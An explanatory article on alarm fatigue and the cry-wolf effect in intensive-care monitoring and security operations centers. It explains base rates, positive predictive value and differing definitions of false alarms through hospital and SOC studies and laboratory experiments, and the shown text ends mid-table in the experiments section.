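# Alarm Fatigue and the Cry-Wolf Effect in Hospitals and Security Operations Centers

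## Why accurate detectors still produce mostly false alarms

Alarm fatigue occurs when people whose work exposes them to many alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. It affects hospital nurses and also computer security analysts, who usually call it alert fatigue. The cry-wolf effect is the narrower case in which people respond less often or less quickly because they have learned that earlier alarms were false. Both stem from the fact that even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event that matters is rare. The accuracy needed to prevent this is far higher than most people would guess.

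### Two alarms, from sensor to decision

A patient in intensive care wears five electrodes on the torso. The bedside monitor uses them to derive seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads, and checks these for dangerous rhythms. One such rhythm is ventricular tachycardia, which can end in cardiac arrest. The monitor beeps continually in threes when it detects six or more beats in a row that start in the heart's lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month, and they print the traces of one tachycardia alarm. Six of the seven leads showed what looked like tachycardia, but the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the patient's blood pressure never changed. The seventh lead was the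 one that does not depend on the right-arm electrode, so their best guess is that a right-handed patient was brushing his or her teeth. The bedside screen normally showed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them. A nurse who heard this alarm could walk to the bed, print out all seven leads, or silence the monitor from the central station without looking.

Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied network sensors that run Suricata, an intrusion detection program that compares traffic with a long list of rules. One rule matches any outgoing web request from a program that identifies itself as "Go-http-client". Programs written in the Go language send that name by default. Some malware keeps the default, but so does plenty of harmless software, and one harmless program can set off an alert with every request it makes.

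The alert goes to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks and responds to attacks. Large organizations often run their own SOC, while others buy the service. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual division of labor. A tier-1 analyst, typically junior, looks at each alert first and checks whether it concerns anything the SOC is supposed to protect, whether other alerts surround it, what else the machine has been doing, and whether there is any sign that an attack succeeded. The analyst then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a tier-2 analyst, who may pass it on to tier 3. The senior tiers investigate in depth, inform the customer and, where necessary, act against the attack. If the Go program turns out to be legitimate, the tier-1 analyst dismisses the alert.

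In neither case did anything break. The traces did look like tachycardia, and the web request did match the rule.

### Four outcomes, and two things a designer can change

A detector that answers yes or no can produce four outcomes.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous event | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless event | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Sensitivity (also "detection rate" or "recall") is the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. A manufacturer can estimate both on a test bench. The base rate is the share of dangerous events among all events monitored, and it depends on the ward or network where the detector is used. Nurses and analysts mostly care about positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, because they see the alarms and hardly ever see the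 events that don't trigger one. PPV depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so a manufacturer can't give one figure that applies everywhere.

Signal detection theory explains how the four outcomes arise. It grew out of radar work in the Second World War, according to the *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a proposal for using the theory in aviation security. The theory assumes that a detector gives every event a score for how dangerous it looks. Dangerous events generally score higher than harmless ones, but the two spreads of scores overlap. The distance between the spreads measures how well the detector tells dangerous events from harmless ones. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, theorists express that distance in standard deviations and write it d′.

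The other quantity is the threshold, the score above which the alarm sounds. Swets (1992) explains in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that evidence comes in degrees and the threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Only better discrimination, from a better sensor or a second one that checks the first, can increase hits and reduce false alarms at the same time.

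Someone writing a Suricata rule faces the same choice in deciding how general to make it, even though the rule has no sensitivity setting. Rule writers favor rules that match a generalized characteristic because they cover more attacks, but Teuwen and Zambon found that these rules caused significantly more needless work for analysts.

The Scurich report calls the acceptable trade between misses and false alarms an inherently subjective value judgment, which seems right, but once someone has made that judgment, the alarm threshold can be calculated. If a designer thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then to minimize expected harm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. That designer knowingly accepts some alarms that have about a 99% chance of being false.

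Medical designers have reasons to favor sensitive alarms. A missed arrhythmia can lead to a death and a lawsuit, while a false alarm sends a nurse to the bed unnecessarily. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, attribute the very sensitive alarms of clinical medicine to the desire for high performance and concern over legal liability. They also warn that with higher thresholds, staff would learn of a patient's decline later and might not be alerted to a life-threatening condition at all. Higher thresholds would not necessarily prevent many false alarms from artifacts either, because toothbrushing that looks like full-blown tachycardia would still exceed them.

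Security engineers reason in the same way. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision (another name for PPV), on the grounds that a missed attack leaves the attacker inside the network, whereas a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm." That is fair for a single alarm, but a thousand false alarms may slow the response to the next true one. In laboratory experiments, people responded more slowly when few warnings were true.

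### Axelsson's arithmetic

Fear of missing a real danger leads to more false alarms, but the rarity of danger is enough on its own to make most alarms false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that the share of alarms that are true (PPV) is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds, because the dangerous condition is so rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms.

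Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

**PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]**

The share of alarms that are true is the number of hits divided by the number of all alarms. In this calculation, sensitivity is multiplied by the base rate, which is tiny when danger is rare, while the false-positive rate is multiplied by 1 − base rate, which is very nearly 1. For half the alarms to be true, a detector that misses nothing therefore needs a false-positive rate about as small as the base rate.

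In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this rule to computer security. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which writes 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million come from attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector flags all 20, the share of its alarms that are false depends only on its false-positive rate.

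| False-positive rate | Attack records flagged per day | Harmless records flagged per day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

A detector that catches every attack record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand still produces fifty false alarms for each true one. Sensitivity affects PPV much less. If the detector in the top row caught 70% of the attack records instead of all of them, PPV would fall only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson therefore concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance more than the ability to recognize attacks does.

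Axelsson's figures can confuse readers who check them, because partway through he starts counting ten records as one "event". The day then has 100,000 events, two of them intrusive, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 yields 100 false alarms instead of 1,000. This cuts interruptions tenfold but leaves PPV the same, because the base rate doesn't change.

Because harmful records are so rare, the absence of an alarm also looks very reliable. Nearly every record the detector doesn't flag is harmless, but 99.998% of all records are harmless anyway, so this is weak evidence that the detector works. The pattern is milder in intensive care. *Attitude of resident doctors towards intensive care units’ alarm settings* cites a study in which 27% of alarms were true and the absence of an alarm was correct 99% of the time.

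Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective, and his figure of two intrusions a day is a guess. The SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied recorded 42 incidents in 390 days, or about one every nine days, at two customers with more than 50,000 internal addresses between them. It counted only attacks in which at least one step had succeeded, while Axelsson counted attempts. Counting attempts on a network that faces the internet would raise the base rate again, since infected machines scan such networks all the time, though few analysts would want an alarm for each scan. Even so, the general conclusion has held up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working SOC in which 0.01% of the daily alerts corresponded to true attacks.

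Most detectors in 2000 fell short of the 1-in-100,000 standard. Axelsson compared published tests and found that anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detectors, which match known attacks, came close to the standard, but some of their results came from simulated traffic, so he left open how well they would work in the field. For the weaker systems, he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would be true.

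Machine learning has since improved detectors but has not solved the problem. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) presents a neural network that catches about 98.8% of the attacks in a benchmark data set, with a false-positive rate of about 2.0%, against 5.5% for an older method. The paper translates this into 1,000 false alerts an hour instead of 2,750, and describes the reduction as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function. It is hard to believe that a team could function with 1,000 false alerts an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At the same rates, the network would flag about 20 attack records and 20,000 harmless ones in Axelsson's million records, so about one alarm in a thousand would be true. This comparison is rough because the benchmark has its own unit of counting.

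An operator could make the alarms more believable by raising the threshold. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, those two percentages would imply a d′ of about 4.3. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 1 in 100,000 would then give a PPV of about one half, but the detector would catch only about 52% of the attack records. Real scores may well depart from a bell curve that far out in the tail, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast.

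### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Many papers report a "false alarm rate", but they define it in two different ways. Some authors mean the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Others mean the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus PPV and is more clearly called the "false-alarm share". In the top row of the table, the false-positive rate is 0.001% and the false-alarm share is 33%. In the bottom row, they are 0.1% and 98%.

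Axelsson's article uses "false alarm rate" in both senses. He formally defines it as the false-positive rate and requires a rate of 1 in 100,000. Elsewhere he supposes that a lone security officer can handle only a few alarms, "especially if the false alarm rate is high (50% or so)". There he must mean the share of alarms that are false, because a 50% false-positive rate would produce half a million false alarms a day at his installation, while a 50% share, with perfect detection, comes to 20.

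Even the definition of "false-positive rate" needs checking. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines it as the share of benign alerts that the analyst wrongly labels malicious. That rate measures the analyst's errors on events that have already set off an alarm, not how many harmless events the detector let pass.

In a hospital study, Drew and colleagues give a "False Positive Rate" of 88.8% for six kinds of heart-rhythm alarm. This is the share of alarms that were false, 11,251 out of 12,671. Strictly, a false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. A heart monitor follows a continuous signal, so the rate depends on how long one event is taken to last. If it lasts ten seconds, the length of the strips that the researchers examined, their 48,173 hours of monitoring contain about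 17.3 million events, nearly all harmless, and the false-positive rate is about 0.065%, or 1 in 1,500. With one-minute events it is about 1 in 260. The same monitor can therefore give a false alarm in fewer than one ten-second strip in a thousand, even though almost nine in ten of these alarms are false.

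## What counts as a false alarm

PPV, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the definition of "true". Drew and colleagues reported that 88.8% of their heart-rhythm alarms were false, meaning that the patient did not have the rhythm the monitor had named. Other researchers also count an alarm as false if it reports something real but unimportant. The choice of definition makes a moderate difference in intensive care and a huge one in network security, where the same set of alerts can be less than a quarter false under one definition and nearly all false under another.

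### Invalid, nuisance and actionable alarms

In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), Paine, Goel and colleagues sort hospital alarms into three kinds. An invalid alarm misrepresents the patient's condition, as when toothbrushing registers as tachycardia. A nuisance alarm is valid, but the condition it reports needs no special attention or treatment. An actionable alarm reports a condition that does need special attention or treatment. They call both invalid and nuisance alarms "nonactionable".

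Whether an alarm is valid depends on what was happening in the patient's body, which a reviewer with good recordings can usually determine afterwards. Drew and colleagues had pairs of nurse scientists rate 300 alarms separately, and the two raters agreed on 95%. Of the 12,671 alarms the team examined, only 15 remained undecided.

Actionability is harder to judge because it also depends on treatment guidelines and on what the staff already know. One patient in the San Francisco study had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and set off 15,296 alarms for it. The patient also set off 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate, because the rate hovered between 130 and 135 beats a minute and the alarm limit was 130. Together, these averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Most of them were presumably valid, but the nurses learned nothing new from them after the first few. A nurse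 could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the fibrillation alarm into a silent message.

An alarm limit can also be wrong for a patient from the start. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, studied 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit. Each baby wore a pulse oximeter, which estimates how much of the blood is carrying oxygen. By default, the alarm sounded below 85% and above 96%. The upper limit makes sense for babies on supplemental oxygen, who can receive too much of it, but an accurate reading of 98% is a good sign in a baby breathing ordinary air. The study protocol recommended that staff disable the upper limit for babies breathing ordinary air, but they did not always do so, and 57% of the oxygen alarms were for high readings.

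### The dip that corrects itself

Premature babies often stop breathing briefly. Suppose a baby's oxygen saturation falls to 82% and the alarm sounds, but the baby starts breathing again and recovers before a nurse reaches the cot. The alarm was valid, but it is less clear whether it was actionable.

A usable definition of an actionable alarm has to include alarms that *should* have led to an intervention or a consultation. If the definition depended only on what the nurse did, an emergency that everyone ignored would count as nonactionable.

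Another option is to classify alarms by duration. Drew and colleagues did this for ventricular tachycardia, because the treatment guideline they followed recommends no drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Such a cut-off is easy to apply to thousands of recordings, but only in hindsight. Five seconds into the dip, nobody knows whether the baby will recover unaided, and a nurse who heads for the cot acts sensibly even if the alarm is later classified as nonactionable. The nonactionable share therefore overstates how many alarms staff could safely have ignored when they sounded.

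Counting alarms one at a time can also hide a pattern that matters. A single dip may need no response, but twenty in a night might persuade a doctor to change the baby's treatment. "Valid but not actionable" is probably still the best label for each dip, as long as nobody takes it to mean the information was worthless.

In San Francisco, 12 tachycardia alarms met the 30-second standard. All of them signaled life-threatening events, and they came from six patients, three of whom had "do not resuscitate" orders. Drew and colleagues count those three patients' alarms as actionable, although the staff were not going to attempt resuscitation. That seems right only if a response can include calling the family or easing the patient's distress, as well as treating the arrhythmia.

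### How common each kind is in hospitals

Paine and colleagues found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms published up to April 2015. The actionable share varied widely.

| Setting | Actionable alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Recovery room, adults and children (one study) | 17% |
| Pediatric intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Pediatric ward (one study) | 1% |

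The 13% and the 1% for children both come from one study by Bonafide and colleagues (2015). The "under 1%" for adult intensive care comes from Drew and colleagues and covers only ventricular tachycardia alarms, judged by the strict 30-second standard. The next lowest result in adult intensive care was 3%.

Paine and colleagues write in their discussion that between 74% and 99% of alarms were nonactionable, but their table includes a ward where 36% of alarms were actionable and 64% were not. The full range in the review is therefore 64% to over 99%.

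Even that range depends on weak studies. Only four of the 24 met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias, and in many of the others a single person decided, unchecked, which alarms were actionable. The review gives no separate share for invalid alarms because the studies measured validity in such different ways. In two studies that reported validity but not actionability, 17% of alarms were valid in a cardiac unit and 75% in an emergency department.

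For a breakdown by kind, the best data are the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms that Drew and colleagues examined.

| Kind of ventricular tachycardia alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Valid, from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode | 334 | 8.7% |
| Valid, other patients, under 30 seconds | 156 | 4.0% |
| Valid, other patients, 30 seconds or longer | 12 | 0.3% |
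| Undecided | 7 | 0.2% |

Most of these alarms were invalid, and most of the valid ones needed no treatment. Only 32% of the ventricular fibrillation alarms were invalid, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a very slow rhythm. Accelerated ventricular rhythm is not treated under the guideline, so none of its 4,361 alarms was actionable, although 224 were valid.

The nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms, a small part of what the monitors produced. In 31 days the five units generated 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% of these were silent text messages, and the remaining 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. The 88.8% figure therefore describes six types of rhythm alarm that made up about 3% of the audible alarms. Nobody checked the rest, including 161,931 breathing alarms, although the researchers often noticed a flat breathing trace in patients who were breathing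 adequately.

A few patients can also dominate such a figure. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most of the leads, set off 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the finding holds, but the exact percentage depends heavily on one patient. Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates at 5 Children’s Hospitals*, counted 147,213 alarms in 24 hours and found a similar concentration. The busiest quarter of the monitored beds produced 71% of the alarms on general wards, 63% in pediatric intensive care and 61% in neonatal intensive care. The study did not assess whether the alarms were valid, but its counts suggest that an average alarm rate describes few actual beds, and that two nurses on the same ward may face very different numbers of alarms.

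The largest recent count comes from the Nairobi study, in which Masabo and colleagues recorded 565,413 alarms in 16,212 hours of monitoring. 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. They infer that many of these were not actionable, which is plausible for babies whose oxygen level fluctuates anyway. But they measured only how long the alarms lasted, and nobody judged whether each one needed a response, so the 87% is not the share of alarms that were false. A short alarm may be an artifact, a dip that corrected itself, or a dip that ended because a nurse was already at the cot. They also excluded a tenth of the monitoring time for poor data quality, mostly because of detached sensors and similar faults, which would have removed many invalid alarms.

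The paper's separate counts of oxygen and pulse alarms add up to 116,265, about a fifth of the 565,413 total, so the total may count some episodes several times.

### Four kinds of security alert

Security analysts need a fourth category, because an attacker can try and fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, use these definitions:

- A **true attack** compromised a system or caused damage.
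- An **attack attempt** was malicious but failed.
- A **benign trigger** correctly matched a security event that has a legitimate explanation.
- A **false positive** is harmless activity that the detector wrongly took for an attack.

Analysts were already using the term "benign trigger" for the security counterpart of the nuisance alarm. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an incident responder in Bulgaria used it to describe alerts whose condition "is perfectly matched" although the circumstances are legitimate. Another interviewee gave the example of rules that detect outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform. The rules work properly, but many companies knowingly run old Java because other software depends on it, so the rules produce a flood of alerts that nobody acts on.

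The line between benign triggers and false positives is less clear than their definitions suggest. One of the SOCs in the study had a customer who sold what was apparently a fold-down table, listed as a "drop table". That phrase is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to enter such commands in web forms, so every sale set off a database attack alert. One could call these alerts benign triggers because the text matched the rule, but by that standard there would be hardly any false positives, since every rule fires when its condition is met.

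A useful test is whether the alert's message to the analyst is true. The outdated Java alert was correct because the machine did run outdated Java. The drop-table alert is a false positive because it reported an attack on the database when there was none, however exactly the words matched. Alerts from the rule for Go programs that Teuwen and Zambon describe could be true or false positives, depending on whether they report a Go program or malware.

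Some alerts correctly report an attack that has already been blocked. For example, a sensor detects a machine on the internet guessing passwords on a server, and a router automatically cuts the connection. The analyst has nothing left to do. Some researchers call such alerts "irrelevant positives". Alahmadi and colleagues object to grouping them with benign triggers, because the attempt was malicious and there was no business reason to ignore it. The distinction makes little difference to an analyst's workload, but it matters a lot when judging the detector, since a detector that reports a failed attack has worked correctly.

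As with the oxygen dip, whether a security alert counts as a false alarm depends partly on hindsight. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. In the month before, the same internet address had scanned at least 175 of the organization's machines, including that server, on five separate days, and had set off five alerts. At the time, those scans looked like all the others.

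Once the attacker controlled the server, the server began guessing passwords on outside machines, which set off seven password-guessing alerts. Such alerts are usually background noise when the guessing comes from outside, but when it comes from inside, they can be evidence that an attack has succeeded.

### 115 million alerts at one SOC

Yang and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, produced between 2018 and 2022 by Zeek, a network monitoring program. The center's nine-member SOC protects thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. It received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, by which time it had a router that automatically blocked the most obvious attackers.

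The researchers sorted only the 14.4 million alerts from the later period.

| Kind of alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The table has no separate row for false positives. Any that occurred are among the unknown alerts, together with undetected attempts, undocumented benign triggers and possibly attacks that the SOC missed. Strict false positives therefore make up at most about 24% of the alerts, but their exact share is unknown.

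The tiny share of alerts that came from true attacks depends heavily on one incident and on how alerts are counted. Of the 1,114 alerts from true attacks, 1,101 came from the database break-in, mostly because the captured server made 1,069 login attempts on other machines and each one set off an alert. Two other attacks produced the remaining 13, so without the break-in the share would have been about one alert in a million. Zeek also merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert. When the researchers undid this merging, the total rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49 million.

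The figure for attack attempts is a minimum. Yang and colleagues counted only attempts that the router had blocked, since it acts only on patterns that the SOC is very confident about. Nearly 97% were network scans, and 58,879 were password guesses. These attempts were not the analysts' main burden because the router had already blocked them. The router also blocked about 2.5 million benign triggers. Excluding everything it blocked, nearly 8 million alerts remained, or 13,764 a day. About 57% of these were benign triggers and 43% were unknown.

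"Benign trigger" is also a broader category in this count than in the definition. About 2.7 million of these alerts came from scans by outside firms that the SOC had hired to test its defenses, and another 1.4 million arose because partner organizations had websites on the center's machines. Both groups fit the definition well, but more than 2.5 million others were messages about failures in Zeek's logging, which have nothing to do with an attack or a business reason for tolerating one. Without these and other informational alerts, benign triggers would fall from 49% of the total to about 30%.

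Sorting the alerts required two SOC analysts' knowledge of the network and a good deal of asking around. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the router but had not documented.

Eleven successful attacks took place between 2018 and 2022, and four of them set off no relevant network alert. In those four, the intruder used a valid account and then did things that a network sensor was unlikely to detect, such as stealing a small amount of data or sending a few phishing emails. Users or other outside parties noticed the attacks instead. The SOC may still have been able to detect them, because the data leave out alerts from software on the machines themselves. After an intruder mined cryptocurrency in one of the four attacks, the SOC wrote a new rule, and an alert went off when someone else later did the same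 thing.

These proportions may differ elsewhere. The center keeps part of its network open to researchers around the world, so it probably attracts more scanning and has more unusual but legitimate traffic than a company behind a strict firewall.

### Who said "99%"

The figure in the title *99% False Positives* comes from one person's remark, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. One of them, a lead analyst at a British firm that runs security monitoring for customers, said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the staff still had to look at them. The remark concerned alarms, which software in these SOCs produces by combining the alerts of many tools, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' count of individual network alerts.

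Before the interviews, the researchers surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Respondents gave few estimates, and these varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. The researchers used the survey to choose interview topics and claim no statistical significance for it.

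Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. None of the 18 SOC analysts and managers they interviewed considered false positives in automatic detection a major issue, but five were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alerts.

Alahmadi and colleagues reconcile the two studies through the definition of "false positive". They think most of the 99% were benign triggers. An analyst may call these "false positives" when complaining about workload and still think the detector works as it should. The same analyst would see no great problem if asked about faulty detection. This explains why people in Kokulu and colleagues' study could worry about the volume of alarms without worrying about false positives.

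The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The analyst who said "99%" did not mention benign triggers in that remark. The Bulgarian responder who said they were very common worked at a different SOC. The "99%" analyst also complained about poor detection, saying that many network rules were unreliable because attackers keep changing their addresses. The survey defined a false positive as a detection "when there was not actually a security event", which suggests the strict meaning, although respondents may also have had benign triggers in mind.

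The studies also differ in ways unrelated to definitions. Ten of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 interviewees were managers, who may not spend their days clearing alerts. Thirteen of the 18 worked in SOCs that protect their own organization, whereas five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited served outside customers. Some interviewees there said analysts report anything suspicious for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Someone can also agree that false positives are frequent without ranking them among the main problems of the job. Definitions probably account for part of the disagreement, but 18 interviews in one study and 21 in the other can't show how much.

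### What "90% false" can mean

Papers often leave out the definition of a false alarm when they cite headline figures from other papers. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives the share of "false alarms" from patient monitors as 86% to 99.5%. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives almost the same range, 85% to 99%, for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". The second wording is safer because studies that count alarms needing no action regularly find shares that high, while the share of invalid alarms can be as low as 25%.

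If someone reports that 90% of alarms are false, the remaining 10% could be any of the following.

| What the author counts as false | What the other 10% are |
|---|---|
| *Hospital:* invalid alarms | Real conditions, many of which may need no response |
| *Hospital:* all nonactionable alarms | Conditions that need attention or treatment |
| *Security:* strict false positives | Correct detections, including benign triggers and failed attacks |
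| *Security:* false positives and benign triggers | Malicious activity, most of it probably unsuccessful |
| *Security:* everything except true attacks | Successful attacks |

If 90% of 1,000 hospital alarms are nonactionable, 100 need a response. Most of the intensive care studies in Paine and colleagues' review found an even higher nonactionable share. If 90% are instead invalid, 100 were triggered by a real event, but far fewer may need treatment. In Drew and colleagues' study, 7% of valid tachycardia alarms were for episodes that lasted long enough to treat, excluding alarms from the patient with the implanted device. At that rate, seven of the 1,000 alarms would be actionable.

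In security, a 90% false alarm rate could be very bad or remarkably good, depending on what counts as false. If only strict false positives count, most of the detector's alerts misidentify the activity that triggered them. If every alert unconnected with a successful attack counts, one alert in ten is connected with one, about 1,300 times the share that Yang and colleagues measured. In their data, the false share is at most 24% if only strict false positives count, between 49% and 73% if benign triggers are included, and 99.99% if failed attacks and all unknown alerts are included as well.

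## The cry-wolf effect in laboratory experiments

Every false alarm takes up someone's time, but it may do more harm by changing how people respond to the next one. Outside the laboratory, people tend to assume that false alarms have this effect. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a thesis on bushfire warnings in Australia, calls the cry-wolf effect "a taken-for-granted phenomenon". Experiments confirm that the effect exists, but people differ more than the fable suggests. When most alarms are false, some people ignore nearly all of them, while others keep responding to a share of them. Most people check whether an alarm is true if they can do so quickly.

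### Breznitz's cancelled threats

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a long series of experiments on the effect in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). His subjects expected an electric shock and received three successive warnings, A, B and C, that it was approaching. In some of the experiments, they also had three minutes in which they could act to protect themselves. To create a false alarm, he cancelled the threat. He then looked at how frightened the same people became at the next threat and whether they protected themselves.

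He called the loss of response after a cancelled threat the false alarm effect, and he found it in both fear and protective behavior. Fear and protective behavior were so closely linked that he designed another experiment to separate them. Most of the subjects who protected themselves had done so as soon as Warning A began, although they could have waited. He suspected that the timing of this decision explained the link with fear, so he used instructions to change how long people had to decide. Early decisions also matter in practice, because if few of the people who don't act on the first warning act on the second or third, a more urgent warning later may not persuade those who have stopped believing the warnings.

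Breznitz's subjects feared for themselves, whereas nurses and analysts respond to danger that mostly threatens someone else. They also have other work to do and receive a mix of true and false alarms. Later experiments came closer to these working conditions.

### Slow responses at low PPV

Getty and colleagues gave participants a tracking task, which needs constant small corrections, and interrupted it with warnings. They varied the PPV of the warnings and measured how long people took to respond. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses, so a participant who stopped tracking to respond to each warning risked a lower tracking score.

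People responded quickly at high PPVs and mostly slowly at low ones. At intermediate PPVs, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so few were close to the average. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), summarizing the earlier work in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that quick responses predominated when at least 39% of the warnings were true, and slow ones at 25%, the lowest PPV that Getty and colleagues tested.

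Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. With so few true warnings, attending to the tracking first was the better strategy, so the slow responders were not necessarily tired or careless. A higher penalty for slow responses would presumably have kept people fast at lower PPVs. The results therefore do not establish a general rule that alarms stop working at a PPV somewhere between 39% and 25%. Getty and colleagues also called the experiment preliminary.

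### Answering some of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people responded to alarms. In the experiment, 138 undergraduates worked on a main task that required thought and quick hand movements while alarms sounded. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each alarm paired a green, yellow or red light with a civilian aircraft cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency, respectively.

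About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. A perfect matcher would answer 25 alarms in 100 when 25 are true. The students tended to answer too many, according to Manzey and colleagues. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy, answering every alarm when 75% were true or ignoring every alarm when 25% were.

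If 25 of 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, someone who matches that rate by answering 25 at random will catch about six true alarms and miss about 19. Whether this is a mistake depends on the consequences of missing a true alarm and of answering a false one.

Urgent alarms improved responses a little. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the article, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates "modestly but significantly", and also affected the speed and accuracy of responses. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, which reduced the harm done by unreliability. Designers could easily overuse urgency, since an urgent tone probably becomes less effective if most of the alarms that use it are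 false.

### When people know the odds

Nurses and analysts mostly receive alarms that are true less than a quarter of the time. Manzey and colleagues tested PPVs from 10% to 90% in four experiments with a total of 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they had to order chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while also inspecting containers of finished product, which arrived at a rate of about six a minute. They were told to treat the two jobs as equally important. An alarm system showed a green light to indicate a good container and a red light to indicate a bad one. The student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass.

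For every participant, the alarm system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers split the participants into five groups and varied only the base rate of bad containers, which gave each group a different PPV, from 10% to 90%.

The 56 students in the first experiment could not check alarms. Each student first practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong. A correct decision about a container earned two points, and a wrong one lost two, whatever the type of error. A correct order of chemicals earned 1.5 points. Students exchanged their points for money at the end.

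When at least 70% of the alarms were true, 16 of the 21 students answered nearly all of them. When 50% or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three, one in each group, answered practically every alarm, even when nine in ten were false.

The group averages concealed this split. In the lowest group, where 10% of the alarms were true, students answered an average of about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the experiment. This average, slightly above the 10% that matching would predict, combined students who ignored nearly every alarm, students who answered a fraction, and one student who answered every alarm. Even the students who answered only some of the alarms did not match their response rate very closely to the share of true alarms.

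| Share of alarms that were true | Share answered by students who answered only some |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
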